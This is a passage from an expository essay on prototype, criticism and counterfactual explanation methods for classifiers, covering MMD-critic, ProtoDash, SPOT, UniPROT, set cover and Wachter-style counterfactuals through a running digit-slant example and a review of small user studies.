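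Yet people who look at criticisms often describe them as outliers. Kim and colleagues describe their USPS digit criticisms this way. *SPOT* (2021) chose MNIST prototypes by a different method, applied a similar witness function and also reported that the criticisms were outliers of their digit class. The display may partly explain these descriptions. It shows each image without the size of its group, so a viewer who sees one heavily slanted 5 cannot tell whether it is alone or stands for 50 others.

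A criticism may also be a mistake in the data. Under the local kernel, a 3 mislabelled as a 5 will have few close neighbours, as will a smudged or badly cropped scan, so either could appear among the criticisms. This would help someone cleaning a data set but confuse someone learning what a 5 looks like. The score alone is not enough to tell a mislabelled 3 from a rare but genuine 5, so a person has to look at the image.

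Finally, a criticism may reflect an incidental feature of the images, such as the background. In 2021, *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* ran MMD-critic on aeroplanes from CIFAR, a collection of small colour photographs. The prototypes were mostly passenger planes in the sky, and many of the criticisms were planes on a white background. The survey concluded that the sky is important for the plane. The images support only the weaker claim that the chosen prototypes represent planes on white backgrounds badly. Testing whether a classifier relies on the sky would require changing the background and seeing whether the prediction changes.

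*Case-based Explainability for Random Forest* (2024) evaluated criticisms quantitatively. Its criticisms had much higher outlier scores than its prototypes, particularly on data about diabetes, blood alcohol and German credit applicants. They were also more varied and farther from the training data. These results confirm that the algorithm found the kind of case it was designed to find, but they don't show whether such cases help anyone.

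Lloyd and Ghahramani warn that estimates of the witness function become unreliable when data have many dimensions, and they reduced their digit images to two dimensions before using it. *Model Criticism in Latent Space* (2017) repeats the warning. The latent space for the ImageNet photographs has 2,048 dimensions. But the witness function can be calculated exactly for a fixed collection of photographs, so the warning matters mainly when drawing conclusions about photographs outside the collection.

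### Dogs and foxes

In the ImageNet illustration, the dogs in costumes are criticisms for one of the two breeds. The criticisms for the other breed include two pictures of dogs in motion and one black-and-white picture. Kim and colleagues judged these results reasonable by eye. A picture of a running dog shows the breed in a new posture, but a black-and-white picture differs mostly in how it was photographed.

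In 2016 they also ran a pilot study on the same data set, and Jitkrittum's slides reproduce the page that reports it. They called a method interpretable if a user can predict its results correctly and efficiently. For each question, participants saw six groups within one species, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and had to say which group a new photograph came from. A random guess would be right 17% of the time.

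Participants worked under four conditions. In one, they saw 100 raw images of each kind of animal. In the other three, they saw smaller sets of equal size, containing either randomly chosen images, prototypes alone, or prototypes with criticisms. Because these sets were the same size, the criticisms presumably replaced some prototypes, and any advantage of one set over another cannot come from seeing more pictures.

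The study had four participants, all men. Each worked under every condition (a within-subject design), and the researchers balanced the order so that practice would not favour any one condition. Each participant answered 21 questions, of which the first three were practice and did not count. The table gives the averages, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Condition | Accuracy | Minutes per question |
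|---|---|---|
| All images | 56% (33) | 1.86 (0.67) |
| Random sample | 55% (38) | 1.31 (0.59) |
| Prototypes only | 75% (41) | 1.04 (0.28) |
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% (20) | 1.37 (0.80) |

Prototypes raised accuracy by 20 points over a random sample, and adding criticisms raised it by another 12.5 points. However, participants took about 20 seconds longer per question with criticisms than with prototypes alone. The researchers' definition of interpretability includes both correctness and efficiency, so criticisms improved the first and reduced the second.

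In a survey afterwards, participants preferred prototypes with criticisms to both the random sample and the full set. The paper quotes one participant who compared them with prototypes alone and found that criticisms made it easier to locate the defining features in the prototypes. That would be a good reason to show exceptions, since they can reveal which features of a typical case matter.

The study is too small to establish the effect. Four people answered 18 scored questions each, for a total of 72 answers. If these were split equally among the conditions, the gap between 75% and 87.5% would be about two answers. The gap is also much smaller than the standard deviation for prototypes alone, which was 41 points. Slides from the talk on the paper give the number of participants as three. Kim and colleagues called the study preliminary and said they intended to run a larger one.

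### What the reviewers objected to

The NIPS reviewers were mostly favourable, and two of them especially praised the user study. Two others raised objections that a larger sample alone would not resolve.

One reviewer pointed out that participants might have done just as well with randomly chosen criticisms. The pilot tested random images alone, but not prototypes combined with random images. Perhaps any mixture of typical and less typical cases helps people, in which case the witness function adds nothing. The same reviewer recommended looking at psychological research on how people learn categories from examples and non-examples.

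The other reviewer thought that the criticism step looked like an outlier selection algorithm and complained that the paper did not compare it with any existing one. In class A, a simple outlier detector, which picks the point farthest from its nearest neighbour, would choose 14 regardless of the prototypes, while MMD-critic chooses it as the first criticism only when there are exactly two prototypes. An outlier detector might therefore repeat something that the prototypes already show. Whether this matters to viewers has to be tested, and Kim and colleagues listed human experiments comparing MMD-critic with outlier methods as future work.

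A better experiment would give every participant the same prototypes and vary only the additional images, which could be MMD-critic's criticisms, random images, outliers or more prototypes. With enough participants, it would answer both reviewers.

### The evidence since 2016

As of October 2026, there seems to be no published test of MMD-critic's criticisms on people larger than the pilot, though researchers still use the method and cite the pilot. *TraNCE* (2025), which explains image classifiers through visual concepts, selects its prototypes with MMD-critic. *ProDG* (2026), which generates prototypes without access to the training data, includes a user study in which volunteers rated how closely the prototypes resembled an input image and chose which of two explanations matched it better. Those tasks assess the quality of prototypes and do not test the value of exceptions.

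*SAMOSA* (2025) comes closest to addressing the question. It presents a method for active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which data points people should label next, and the method deliberately includes atypical ones. Citing the 2016 pilot, the paper suggests that seeing atypical cases might also help annotators label more accurately. Its experiments cannot test this because they assume that annotators never make mistakes, and the paper leaves the question for future work.

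## Other ways to choose prototypes: representing a class or setting it apart

With two prototypes, MMD-critic represents class A by 2 and 8, and the 5 at 14 appears only as a criticism. Some other selection rules give 14 its own prototype or move another prototype towards it, and others rank it ahead of every member of the largest group. The results differ because some rules select the few cases that best represent the class, while others also take neighbouring classes into account and favour cases that are hard to mistake for members of those classes.

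### Staying close to every member

The k-medoids method, which needs no kernel, scores a set of prototypes (or medoids) by adding up the distance from each data point to its nearest prototype. The best set has the smallest total.

The best pair of prototypes for class A is 2 and 9, with a total distance of 8. The members 1, 3 and 8 are each one unit from a prototype, and 14 is five units from 9. Replacing 9 with 8 raises the total distance to 9, because 14 is then six units from its nearest prototype. MMD-critic does not favor 9 over 8 on this basis, since its kernel value is practically zero at a distance of five or six.

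This pull on k-medoids gets stronger with distance. If the isolated 5 had a slant of more than 20 degrees, the best pair would be the member at 3 degrees and the isolated 5 itself, and the nearest prototype to the members at 8 and 9 degrees would be the one at 3. A badly cropped scan with a measured slant of 40 degrees could therefore become one of the two prototypes. MMD-critic would choose the same two prototypes whether the isolated member was at 14 degrees or at 40. A user has reason to prefer MMD-critic if they suspect errors in the data, and k-medoids if they want every genuine case to be close to a prototype.

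The usual algorithm for k-medoids, partitioning around medoids, has a BUILD step that adds prototypes greedily and a SWAP step that exchanges them for other points as long as this lowers the total. For class A, BUILD starts with 3 or 8, which tie, and ends with either 3 and 9 or 2 and 8. Both pairs have a total of 9, and one swap turns either pair into 2 and 9. A swap step would also help MMD-critic, which greedily chooses 2, 8, 14 and 1. Replacing 2 with 3 would give the best set of four.

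### Giving prototypes weights

Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, keep MMD as the measure but give each prototype its own weight, where MMD-critic weights them all equally. For n data points x and prototypes z with weights w, their method minimises:

MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/n) Σ wⱼ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + Σ wᵢwⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

No weight may be negative, because a viewer could hardly make sense of an example that counts against its own class. The algorithm has four steps:

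1. For every point not yet chosen, take its average similarity to the data and subtract its weighted similarity to the current prototypes.
2. Add the point with the largest difference.
3. Recompute all the weights to make the MMD as small as possible.
4. Repeat until the set is large enough or the improvement falls below a chosen threshold.

The difference in step 1 is the witness function with weights added. ProtoDash therefore chooses the point that the current prototypes under-represent most as its next prototype, whereas MMD-critic might show that point as a criticism. The table gives the differences for class A, with the point chosen in each round in bold.

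| Candidate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.290 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 2 | **0.369** | – | – | – |
| 3 | 0.290 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 8 | 0.268 | **0.268** | – | – |
| 9 | 0.268 | 0.268 | 0.105 | **0.105** |
| 14 | 0.167 | 0.167 | **0.167** | – |

The first three prototypes are the same as MMD-critic's, but the fourth is 9 instead of 1. With three prototypes, the weights are 0.369 for 2, 0.268 for 8 and 0.167 for 14, and they reduce the squared MMD from 0.073 to 0.040. With equal weights, the set 1, 3 and 8, which has nothing near 14, had almost the same squared MMD as 2, 8 and 14. With free weights its squared MMD is 0.055, clearly worse than 0.040, because including 14 no longer means giving it a third of the total weight.

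Letting the weights vary weakens the guarantee, because the best score for a set then does not always have diminishing returns. Gurumoorthy and colleagues prove that this score is "weakly submodular", which means that the sum of the gains from adding several items separately, divided by the gain from adding them all at once, stays above some positive number γ. For a function with diminishing returns, this ratio is always at least 1. Greedy selection achieves at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best possible score, which is 63% if γ is 1 and 39% if it is 0.5. This result holds for any symmetric positive definite kernel. The Gaussian kernel meets that condition at every width as long as no two data points are identical, whereas MMD-critic's theorem needs an extremely narrow kernel.

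For class A, the lower bound on γ that they derive from the kernel scores is 0.21, so the guarantee is only about 19%. It applies to ProtoGreedy, a slower version that recomputes the weights for every candidate before choosing one, and ProtoDash's guarantee is even weaker. Yet both versions find the best set of three here, and Gurumoorthy and colleagues found their performance practically indistinguishable in tests.

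ProtoDash can also choose prototypes from one data set to represent another. In one of the 2017 tests, the researchers chose prototypes from a large retailer's regular customers to represent members of its loyalty scheme. The set contained about 1.5 million customers, too many to review, but the weights ranked them. The researchers showed the top 100 to the retailer's experts and learned that 83 had since joined the scheme. The paper gives no comparable figure for customers picked at random or by another method, so it is hard to tell how much the weights contributed to this success.

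A second test used health questionnaires from a US government survey. Prototypes from the questionnaire on early childhood best represented the answers on income, and the paper takes this to show that early childhood affects income most. But the method only compares distributions, and a close match between two distributions is not evidence of causation.

### Moving the data to the prototypes

*SPOT* replaces MMD with optimal transport, which measures the gap between two distributions as the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance it travels. If the prototypes' weights are free, the plan that requires the least work sends every data point to its nearest prototype, and each prototype's weight is the share of the data it receives. When the prototypes come from the same data set they represent, the work is the average distance to the nearest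 prototype, and SPOT has the same objective as k-medoids.

The methods would give the same three prototypes of class A different weights:

| Prototype | 2 | 8 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD-critic | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| ProtoDash, rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| SPOT | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

SPOT's weights are easy to explain because they are the shares of the class nearest to each prototype, which are half for 2, a third for 8 and a sixth for 14. ProtoDash gives less weight to 2 because 1 and 3 count only in part, each with a similarity of 0.607 to 2. Its raw weights add up to 0.80 and can't be read directly as shares, so SPOT's weights are better for showing a viewer how common each form is.

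SPOT's objective is submodular for any distance, so the 63% theorem applies without the conditions that MMD-critic needs. But the theorem guarantees at least 63% of the best possible similarity score, and SPOT computes similarities by subtracting each distance from a constant larger than all of them. With a constant of 14, the best pair in class A has a total distance of 8 and scores 6 × 14 − 8 = 76. The worst pair, 1 and 2, has a total distance of 26 and scores 58, which is 76% of the best, so every possible pair satisfies the guarantee.

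In *ProtoBandit*, Roy Chaudhuri, Jawanpuria and Mishra (2022) show that SPOT's greedy algorithm makes the same choices as the BUILD step of k-medoids. The greedy algorithm has no SWAP step, so in class A it stops at a total of 9. Their method estimates similarities from random samples of the data and needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer comparisons for results of similar quality.

In tests from 2021, *SPOT* reports higher nearest-prototype accuracy than MMD-critic and ProtoDash on MNIST, USPS and ImageNet. On ImageNet it took 55 seconds, compared with 711 for MMD-critic and 911 for ProtoDash. The speed is a real advantage, but the accuracy test favours SPOT, because a nearest-prototype classifier does well when every image has a prototype close by, which is almost exactly what SPOT optimises. MMD-critic and ProtoDash are designed to match proportions, which the test does not measure.

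### Equal weights and small classes

Chanda, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) return to equal weights in *UniPROT*, the most recent of these methods. They object that k-medoids gives its prototypes very uneven weights, and that small classes tend to get the low-weight ones. They also say weighted prototypes are hard for people to interpret, citing psychological work suggesting that uneven emphasis can bias perception. Gurumoorthy and colleagues argue the opposite, that weights help people judge how important each prototype is. Settling this would require showing people the same prototypes with and without weights.

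UniPROT also uses optimal transport, but each of the k prototypes must receive exactly 1/k of the data. This rule makes greedy selection difficult, because a prototype can become more valuable as others are added. Chanda and colleagues avoid this by fixing k at the start and leaving part of the data unassigned until all k prototypes are chosen. The new objective has diminishing returns, and the same sets are still optimal, so greedy selection has the 63% guarantee. The faster approximation they use in practice has a weaker guarantee. If a user later asks for more prototypes, the earlier ones may change, which can't happen with MMD-critic.

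The UniPROT experiments used skewed collections of images. Two of the ten MNIST digits each made up only 5% of the images in one collection and only 3% in another. The algorithm chose prototypes without seeing the labels, and a nearest-prototype classifier then used those prototypes. On the rare classes, the classifier was more accurate with UniPROT's prototypes than with those from k-medoids, both for these digits and for CIFAR photographs. These experiments again measured a classifier's accuracy, so they did not test the claim about human interpretation. The remaining experiments used UniPROT to choose training examples for language models.

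Class A shows a limit of equal weights. With three prototypes, each must receive two members, and the smallest possible total distance is 11. The set 2, 8 and 14 achieves this, with 3 assigned to 8 and 9 assigned to 14, but so does the set 2, 8 and 9, with 14 assigned to 9. Under k-medoids, where weights can differ, the first set is better, with a total of 3 compared with 7 for the second. Equal weights may help a rare class that makes up at least 1/k of the data, but a smaller group can still end up without a prototype.

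### Covering a class and avoiding its rivals

When prototypes are selected separately for each class, the rules so far would choose the same 5s whether or not the data set also contained 6s. Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, take the other classes into account. They aim for as few prototypes as possible, with every training example near a prototype of its own class and not near one of any other class.

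To define "nearby", they draw a ball of fixed radius around each prototype and say that the prototype covers the points inside it. Their method then minimises the sum of three costs:

- the number of points that no prototype of their own class covers,
- the number of times a prototype covers a point of another class,
- a charge for each prototype, usually one divided by the number of data points.

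The penalty is so small that it mostly just breaks ties. The user sets the radius, for instance by testing several values on held-out data, and the radius determines the number of prototypes.

This is a version of set cover, a problem with no known algorithm that is both exact and always fast. Bien and Tibshirani prefer a greedy approximation. At each step, it scores each candidate prototype by the number of new members of its class it would cover, minus the number of points it would cover from other classes and the penalty for adding a prototype. It adds the candidate with the highest score and stops when no score is positive. Exact solutions may now be feasible for moderate data sets. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, report that better algorithms and hardware have made solvers for this general kind of problem between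 a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s.

For class A alone, with a radius of 1.5, the greedy method picks 2, then 8 or 9, then 14, and stops. Every group gets a prototype, however small, which MMD-critic does not guarantee. With a radius of 5.5, the prototypes 3 and 9 cover the whole class.

Now suppose that a second class, B, has three members with slants of 1, 2 and 3, the same as half of class A. With a radius of 1.5, a prototype at 2 still covers three members of class A, but it also covers all three members of class B, so it no longer brings a gain, and neither does a prototype at 1 or 3. The method represents class A by 8 (or 9) and 14 and leaves out its largest group. Class B gets no prototypes, because nothing sets it apart from class A.

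Real digits differ in more than one feature, so the effect is milder. Bien and Tibshirani ran the method on the 7,291 training images of the USPS set and printed the first 88 prototypes. The 7s include some with a serif and some without, but none that look much like a 1. The digits 0 and 1 are about equally common in the data, but the prototypes include many more 0s because people write 0 in more varied ways. Set cover uses more prototypes where a class varies more, whereas MMD-critic would choose them to match how often each form occurs.

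### Summaries that highlight differences

*Comparative Document Summarisation via Classification* (Bista, Mathews and colleagues, 2018) applies the same idea to MMD to show readers how news on a topic changed from one period to another. In its example, coverage of climate change shifts from the Paris agreement in February to coral bleaching in March, while articles on rising sea levels appear throughout. A comparative summary of March should therefore feature the bleaching but can omit sea levels, which would not help a reader tell the two months apart.

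They describe good prototypes in terms of two imaginary classifiers. No classifier should be able to tell the prototypes from other articles in their own group, while some classifier should be able to tell them from articles in other groups. Training real classifiers for every candidate set would take too long, so they use MMD as a stand-in. The score for the prototypes P of a group is:

−MMD²(P, own group) + λ MMD²(P, other groups)

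When λ is zero, this is MMD-critic's objective applied to each group separately. As λ rises, the prototypes move away from the other groups. The best single prototype for class A, with class B as the rival, is 2 when λ is below about 0.14 and 8 or 9 when λ is above that.

Subtracting one MMD from another weakens the penalty for redundant prototypes. Both MMDs contain the average similarity between prototypes, so the subtraction cancels more of this term as λ rises, and all of it when λ is 1. The best pair for class A is then 8 and 9, which are right next to each other. Bista and colleagues therefore also propose a variant without the term that rewards similar prototypes. It would choose 8 (or 9) and 14, as set cover does.

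They optimise these scores in two ways. The first is greedy selection, which adds one article at a time. The second treats the prototypes as points that can move freely, adjusts them all together by following the gradient of the score, then replaces each with the nearest real article.

#### The test with crowd workers

The researchers tested four kinds of summary on people, using 1,543 articles about a controversy over beef bans, mainly in India. They grouped the articles by month, from June 2017 to July 2018, and compared pairs of months. Of the 91 pairs, they kept 21 on which the automatic methods had done well, because people in preliminary trials seemed unable to do the task on harder pairs.

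Workers in India saw four representative articles from each of two months, without knowing which method had chosen them. They then assigned new articles to one of the two months. The test used the same 126 new articles for every method and collected three judgments on each, or 378 per method. A worker who guessed would be right half the time.

| How the summary was chosen | Correct judgments (of 378) | Accuracy |
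|---|---|---|
| Difference of MMDs, by gradient | 270 | 71% |
| Closeness to the nearest prototype, greedily | 243 | 64% |
| k-means, a clustering method | 240 | 63% |
| Difference of MMDs, greedily | 235 | 62% |

Workers who saw the gradient summaries were about 7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the next best kind, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.05, one-sided). Between 25 and 31 workers judged each kind, so this is much better evidence than the pilot study of MMD-critic, which had four participants.

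The experiment is weaker evidence that contrasting groups helps. The first-place and last-place summaries used the same contrasting score and differed only in how the algorithm optimised it, by gradient for the first and greedily for the last. Two methods that ignore the other month did slightly better than the greedy version. Bista and colleagues suggest that greedy selection tends to choose early prototypes that are close together, which matters when readers see only four. To isolate the value of contrast, the experiment would have needed summaries that minimise ordinary MMD by gradient, with no term for the other month.

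The crowd workers saw no summaries from MMD-critic, but the researchers did include it in an automatic comparison on USPS digits. With two examples per digit, a nearest-neighbour classifier reached 56% accuracy with MMD-critic, 81% with the difference of MMDs and 82% with k-means. MMD-critic was at a disadvantage because it selected from unlabelled images, half of its examples were criticisms, and it sometimes chose no examples of a digit, while the other methods had to pick the same number for every digit. The result supports running MMD-critic separately for each class, but it does not show that contrast helps, since k-means did just as well without it.

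### Typical or distinctive

A typical member of a class can still share most of its features with a rival class. Half of class A has a slant between 1 and 3, as does all of class B. A viewer who sees a 5 with a slant of 2 therefore learns what many 5s look like, but not how to tell them from class B. The 5 with a slant of 14 could not belong to class B, but it is the least typical member of class A. When the common form of a class is also the common form of its rival, no choice of λ or radius can make one example both represent the class and set it apart.

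Choosing a rule therefore requires deciding what the viewer wants to know. The last column shows what each rule selects for class A when class B is present. Set cover uses a radius of 1.5, and the difference of MMDs uses λ = 1.

| Rule | Question it answers | Two prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| MMD-critic, ProtoDash | What forms does the class take, and how common are they? | 2 and 8 (or 9) |
| k-medoids | Which cases keep the members as close as possible to an example? | 2 and 9 |
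| UniPROT | Which cases can each stand for an equal share of the class? | 2 and 9 |
| Set cover | Which cases represent the class without resembling another? | 8 (or 9) and 14 |
| Difference of MMDs | What does the class have that the others lack? | 8 and 9 |

The experiments with people have tested only part of this list. Participants in the MMD-critic pilot had to say which group of animals a photograph came from, and the crowd workers had to say which month an article came from. Both tasks reward examples that tell groups apart, but they don't show whether viewers come away with an accurate idea of a group as a whole. Someone who had seen only 8 and 14 might do well at separating 5s from class B, but would probably say that few 5s have a slant below five degrees, when half of them do. An experiment could ask the same viewers both kinds of question to see whether one set of examples works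 for both.

Distinctive examples also depend on which other classes are in the data set. If class B were removed, set cover would put 2 back among the prototypes of class A, although nothing in class A had changed. This dependence is useful to a clerk who has to separate 5s from the other nine digits, because the examples fit that task. For someone who wants to know how people write 5s, the other digits should make no difference, so a rule that uses only the class's own examples is the better choice.

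## The case for counterfactuals

When a classifier labels a handwritten 5 as a 3, a counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the image that would have made the label a 5. Supporters defend this kind of explanation with a philosophical theory about what people mean when they ask why.

### Why this rather than that

Lipton begins *Making a Difference* by noting that one event can have different explanations for different people. A peasant may attribute a famine in India to the drought, while someone at the World Health Organization may attribute it to the government's failure to store food. Both can be right because they answer different questions. The drought explains why India had a famine this year and not in other years, while the failure to store food explains why India had one when other countries did not.

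In Lipton's account, we explain a contrast by citing a cause that made the difference. If Smith develops paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones does not, Smith's syphilis explains the contrast only if Jones did not have syphilis.

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, brought this theory to explainable AI. He uses Lipton's terms "fact" for what happened and "foil" for the alternative that did not. In his example, a system sorts pictures of arthropods, and a user asks why it labelled one a beetle instead of a spider. The system can simply answer that the animal has six legs, while spiders have eight. A complete explanation of the label would also need to cover the eyes, wings and stinger.

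Lipton adds that an investigator would ideally compare Smith with Smith himself, in a world where he had not fallen ill. Nobody can observe that world, so investigators instead compare him with Jones, a real person who resembles him. With a classifier, the ideal comparison is possible, because anyone can alter an input and run the model again. This seems the best reason to expect counterfactuals to work well for classifiers.

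### Questions without a foil

Miller goes further than Lipton and writes that people request only contrastive explanations. But he reports that Van Bouwel and Weber think people also ask non-contrastive questions, typically out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports that Ruben doubts that all causal explanation is contrastive and thinks traditional theories could account for it even if it were.

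Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, gives examples from machine learning. If a model is a simple formula with a few variables, the formula itself can be a full answer to someone who asks why they received a certain prediction, with no foil. He also objects that a contrast can exclude what needs explaining. Asking what an applicant should change treats the classifier as fixed, when the applicant may have better reason to ask whether the bank should use a different one.

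I would not want to rest the case for counterfactuals on the claim that every question has a foil.

The person with the misread form had a foil in mind, but the clerk who asked what the classifier counts as a 5 did not, and a few prototypes answer the clerk's question more directly than counterfactuals do.

Even then, the explainer has to know which foil the person means. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, studied this with 200 participants and 15 short stories. In one story, Sally opens a window in a hot room and someone asks why. One group of participants chose the alternative that the questioner probably had in mind. Other groups judged which alternative they had expected, which was closest to what happened, and which could have happened instead. Judgments of what could have happened matched the first group's choices best, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with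 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for prior expectation.

The stories were about people, not classifiers, and the three judgments were strongly correlated, but the result still counts against letting the algorithm pick whichever class is easiest to reach. If a classifier misreads a handwritten 5 as a 3, the smallest change that alters its prediction might turn the digit into an 8, which doesn't help a writer who wants to know why it wasn't read as a 5. A system can avoid this by asking the user to name the foil.

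### The closest real case

The nearest unlike neighbour is the real case from another class that is closest to the query. If the user has named a foil, a program searches only that class.

This case has the same role as Jones. Because it is real, it cannot be an impossible image or an applicant with a negative income. But it will usually differ from the query in many ways that had no effect on the outcome. The real 5 nearest to a misread digit may have thicker strokes and a smaller lower curve as well as a different top, and the viewer has to guess which difference mattered. In lending, the method would also require showing an applicant another customer's file.

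### Wachter and colleagues' loss

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, construct the counterfactual instead of looking for one in the data. They wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without having to learn how the model works inside. For a query x, their method looks for the changed input x′ that solves:

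min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the changed input and y′ is the output the user wants. The squared term is a penalty for missing that target, and d(x, x′) is a penalty for moving away from the query. The number λ sets how heavily a miss counts. Training a neural network means adjusting its weights until its outputs fit the data, whereas this method keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input:

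1. Start from a random x′.
2. Adjust x′ to make the loss as small as possible.
3. Increase λ and adjust again, until the output is close enough to the target.
4. Repeat from other random starting points and keep the best result.

The distance adds up the change in each feature k, divided by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of its values from their own median:

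d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The division makes a change count for less in a feature that varies a lot. Adding absolute differences instead of squared ones tends to concentrate the change in a few features, so the explanation fits in a short sentence.

Wachter and colleagues show how much the choice of distance matters, using a neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. For each of five students, they looked for changes that would produce an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, and race limited to the two values in the data, one student's grade-point average had to rise from 2.7 to 8.4 and another's had to fall from 3.7 to −1.6. With the weighted distance, the grades stayed the same and the exam scores moved by plausible amounts. For the two Black students, the counterfactual also changed their race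 to white, showing that the model's predictions depended on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that the predictions are independent of race, because it mentions only some of the factors the prediction depends on.

For the running example, class A gets a new neighbour. Class B now has three members, with slants of 17, 18 and 19 degrees, in place of the overlapping class B of the previous section. The classifier assigns every slant above 15.5 to class B. Suppose that its score for class B is 1/(1 + e^(15.5 − x)), which is 0.5 at the boundary and 0.18 at the query, 14. The nine members of the two classes have a MAD of 7. With a target score of 0.51, just over the boundary, the loss gives:

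| λ | Changed slant x′ | Score for class B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.00 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 15.43 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 15.53 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 15.54 | 0.51 |

When λ is 1, the penalty for moving is larger than the penalty for missing the target, so the slant stays at 14. By the time λ reaches 100, the slant has crossed the boundary, and larger values of λ move it no further than 15.54.

### Keeping the result near the data

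This loss does not require x′ to resemble a real case. Dhurandhar and colleagues added that requirement in their 2018 contrastive explanation method (CEM). CEM looks for a "pertinent negative", a minimal set of features whose absence keeps the query in its class. For example, a 4 with an open top may count as a 4 partly because it lacks the top bar that would make it a 9.

CEM's loss has one part that pushes the prediction out of the original class and another that keeps the change small and confined to a few features. A third part measures how badly an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress inputs and rebuild them, rebuilds the changed input. An autoencoder trained on real digits rebuilds ordinary digits well and strange ones badly, so this part penalizes changes that make a digit look strange.

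REVISE, a 2019 method whose authors include Kim and Koyejo of MMD-critic, searches the latent space of a generative model, which turns each point in that space into a realistic input. The method first finds the latent point that corresponds to the query. It then moves that point in small steps, generating an input at each step and running the classifier on it, until the prediction changes. A penalty on the distance between the generated input and the query keeps the change small. *Towards Actionable Explanations from Black-Box Decision-Making Systems* (2019), a short abstract, describes the same general plan of modelling the data and then finding the "smallest" set of changes that improves a person's outcome.

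Both methods make the explanation depend on a second model. If the generative model was trained on few heavily slanted 5s, REVISE may straighten a slanted query before it changes anything else, and the viewer could mistake the straightening for part of the explanation. Other methods pull the search towards a prototype of the new class.

### What the user learns about class B

The table compares three examples that someone could show for the query 14. The last column uses the kernel from the earlier sections.

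| Example | Slant | Change from the query | Average similarity to class B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal edit | 15.54 | 1.54 | 0.13 |
| Nearest unlike neighbour | 17 | 3 | 0.58 |
| Prototype of class B | 18 | 4 | 0.74 |

The minimal edit shows how close the query came to a different result, so it is the best answer for a writer who wants to know how much more slant would have changed the outcome. The nearest unlike neighbour shows that real members of class B exist three degrees away. The prototype shows a typical member of class B but does not show how much of the four-degree difference was necessary.

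The minimal edit gives little information about class B because it depends only on the query and the boundary. If the members of class B had slants of 27, 28 and 29 and the boundary stayed where it was, the edit would still end at 15.54. The nearest unlike neighbour would move to 27, but it reflects only one member. With that member at 17, the neighbour would be the same whether the other two were at 18 and 19 or at 40 and 60.

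### Changes too small to see

Few people could tell a slant of 14 from one of 15.5 by eye. The problem is worse with photographs, where a change too small to see may alter the prediction. Researchers who study attacks on classifiers call these changes adversarial perturbations. DeepFool, a method from 2016, searches for the smallest change to an image that alters its class, and Wachter and colleagues describe the result as "a counterfactual by a different name". A clerk shown two 3s that look identical learns nothing about 5s from the fact that the classifier labels one of them a 5.

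Wachter and colleagues reply that standard attacks use unsuitable distances, which spread tiny changes over many pixels. A distance that favours a few larger changes produces explanations that people can read. This works well for a loan application with ten entries, but less well for an image, where a few altered pixels may look like dust. They also suggest that the altered images lie slightly outside the space of real ones, and in 2017 they thought that counterfactuals for images would be unreliable until researchers could describe that space better. CEM and REVISE attempt to do so. By 2026, plausibility had become one of the usual criteria for a counterfactual, along with closeness, few changed features and changes that a person could actually make (Stefanowski, 2026, *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*).

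A counterfactual accurately describes the classifier's behavior even when the edit is invisible to people. A developer would want to know that changing a few faint pixels can change the classifier's answer from 3 to 5, even though the clerk has no use for that fact.

### Results without data behind them

Laugel and colleagues (2019) identified the related problem that a classifier can assign a region to a class even though no training case of that class lies there. Suppose the classifier in the running example also assigned slants between 5 and 6 to class B. The minimal edit for the member at 8 would then reduce its slant to just under 6, and the user would conclude that members of class B are more upright, when they all slant more.

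They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training case of its new class without leaving that class's region. The edit to just under 6 is unjustified, because any path from there to 17 crosses class A. In tests on several data sets, they found a high risk of unjustified counterfactuals and reported that most methods of the time did not distinguish them from justified ones.

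A nearest unlike neighbour passes this test automatically if the classifier labels it correctly. The method has to check counterfactuals against members of class B, not just against the data in general. The false region in the example is only two degrees from real members of class A at 3 and 8, so a penalty for distance from the data might do little to keep counterfactuals out of it. Stefanowski lists a criterion of this kind, that the counterfactual should lie where the expected class dominates.

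### Many equally good answers

Lipton noticed that it is hard to reason backwards from a different outcome to a different past. If the match had not lit, perhaps nobody struck it, or perhaps it was damp. Counterfactual explanations have the same difficulty, since they start from the outcome the user wants and work back to an input. Alice might have got her loan with a higher income, smaller debts or a bit of both, and the distance function determines which of these counts as closest.

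A counterfactual also depends on the method used to generate it. Stefanowski reports that even very similar methods produce substantially different counterfactuals, that the usual criteria for judging them often conflict, and that no method is best overall. An applicant who received different counterfactuals from two programs could reasonably doubt that either gave the reason for the decision.

Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several varied counterfactuals. Each can be true, and an applicant who cannot change one thing may be able to change another. Their method finds varied counterfactuals without extra work, because it searches from random starting points and different runs can end at different solutions. The drawback is that the explanation gets longer, when part of a counterfactual's appeal is that it is short.

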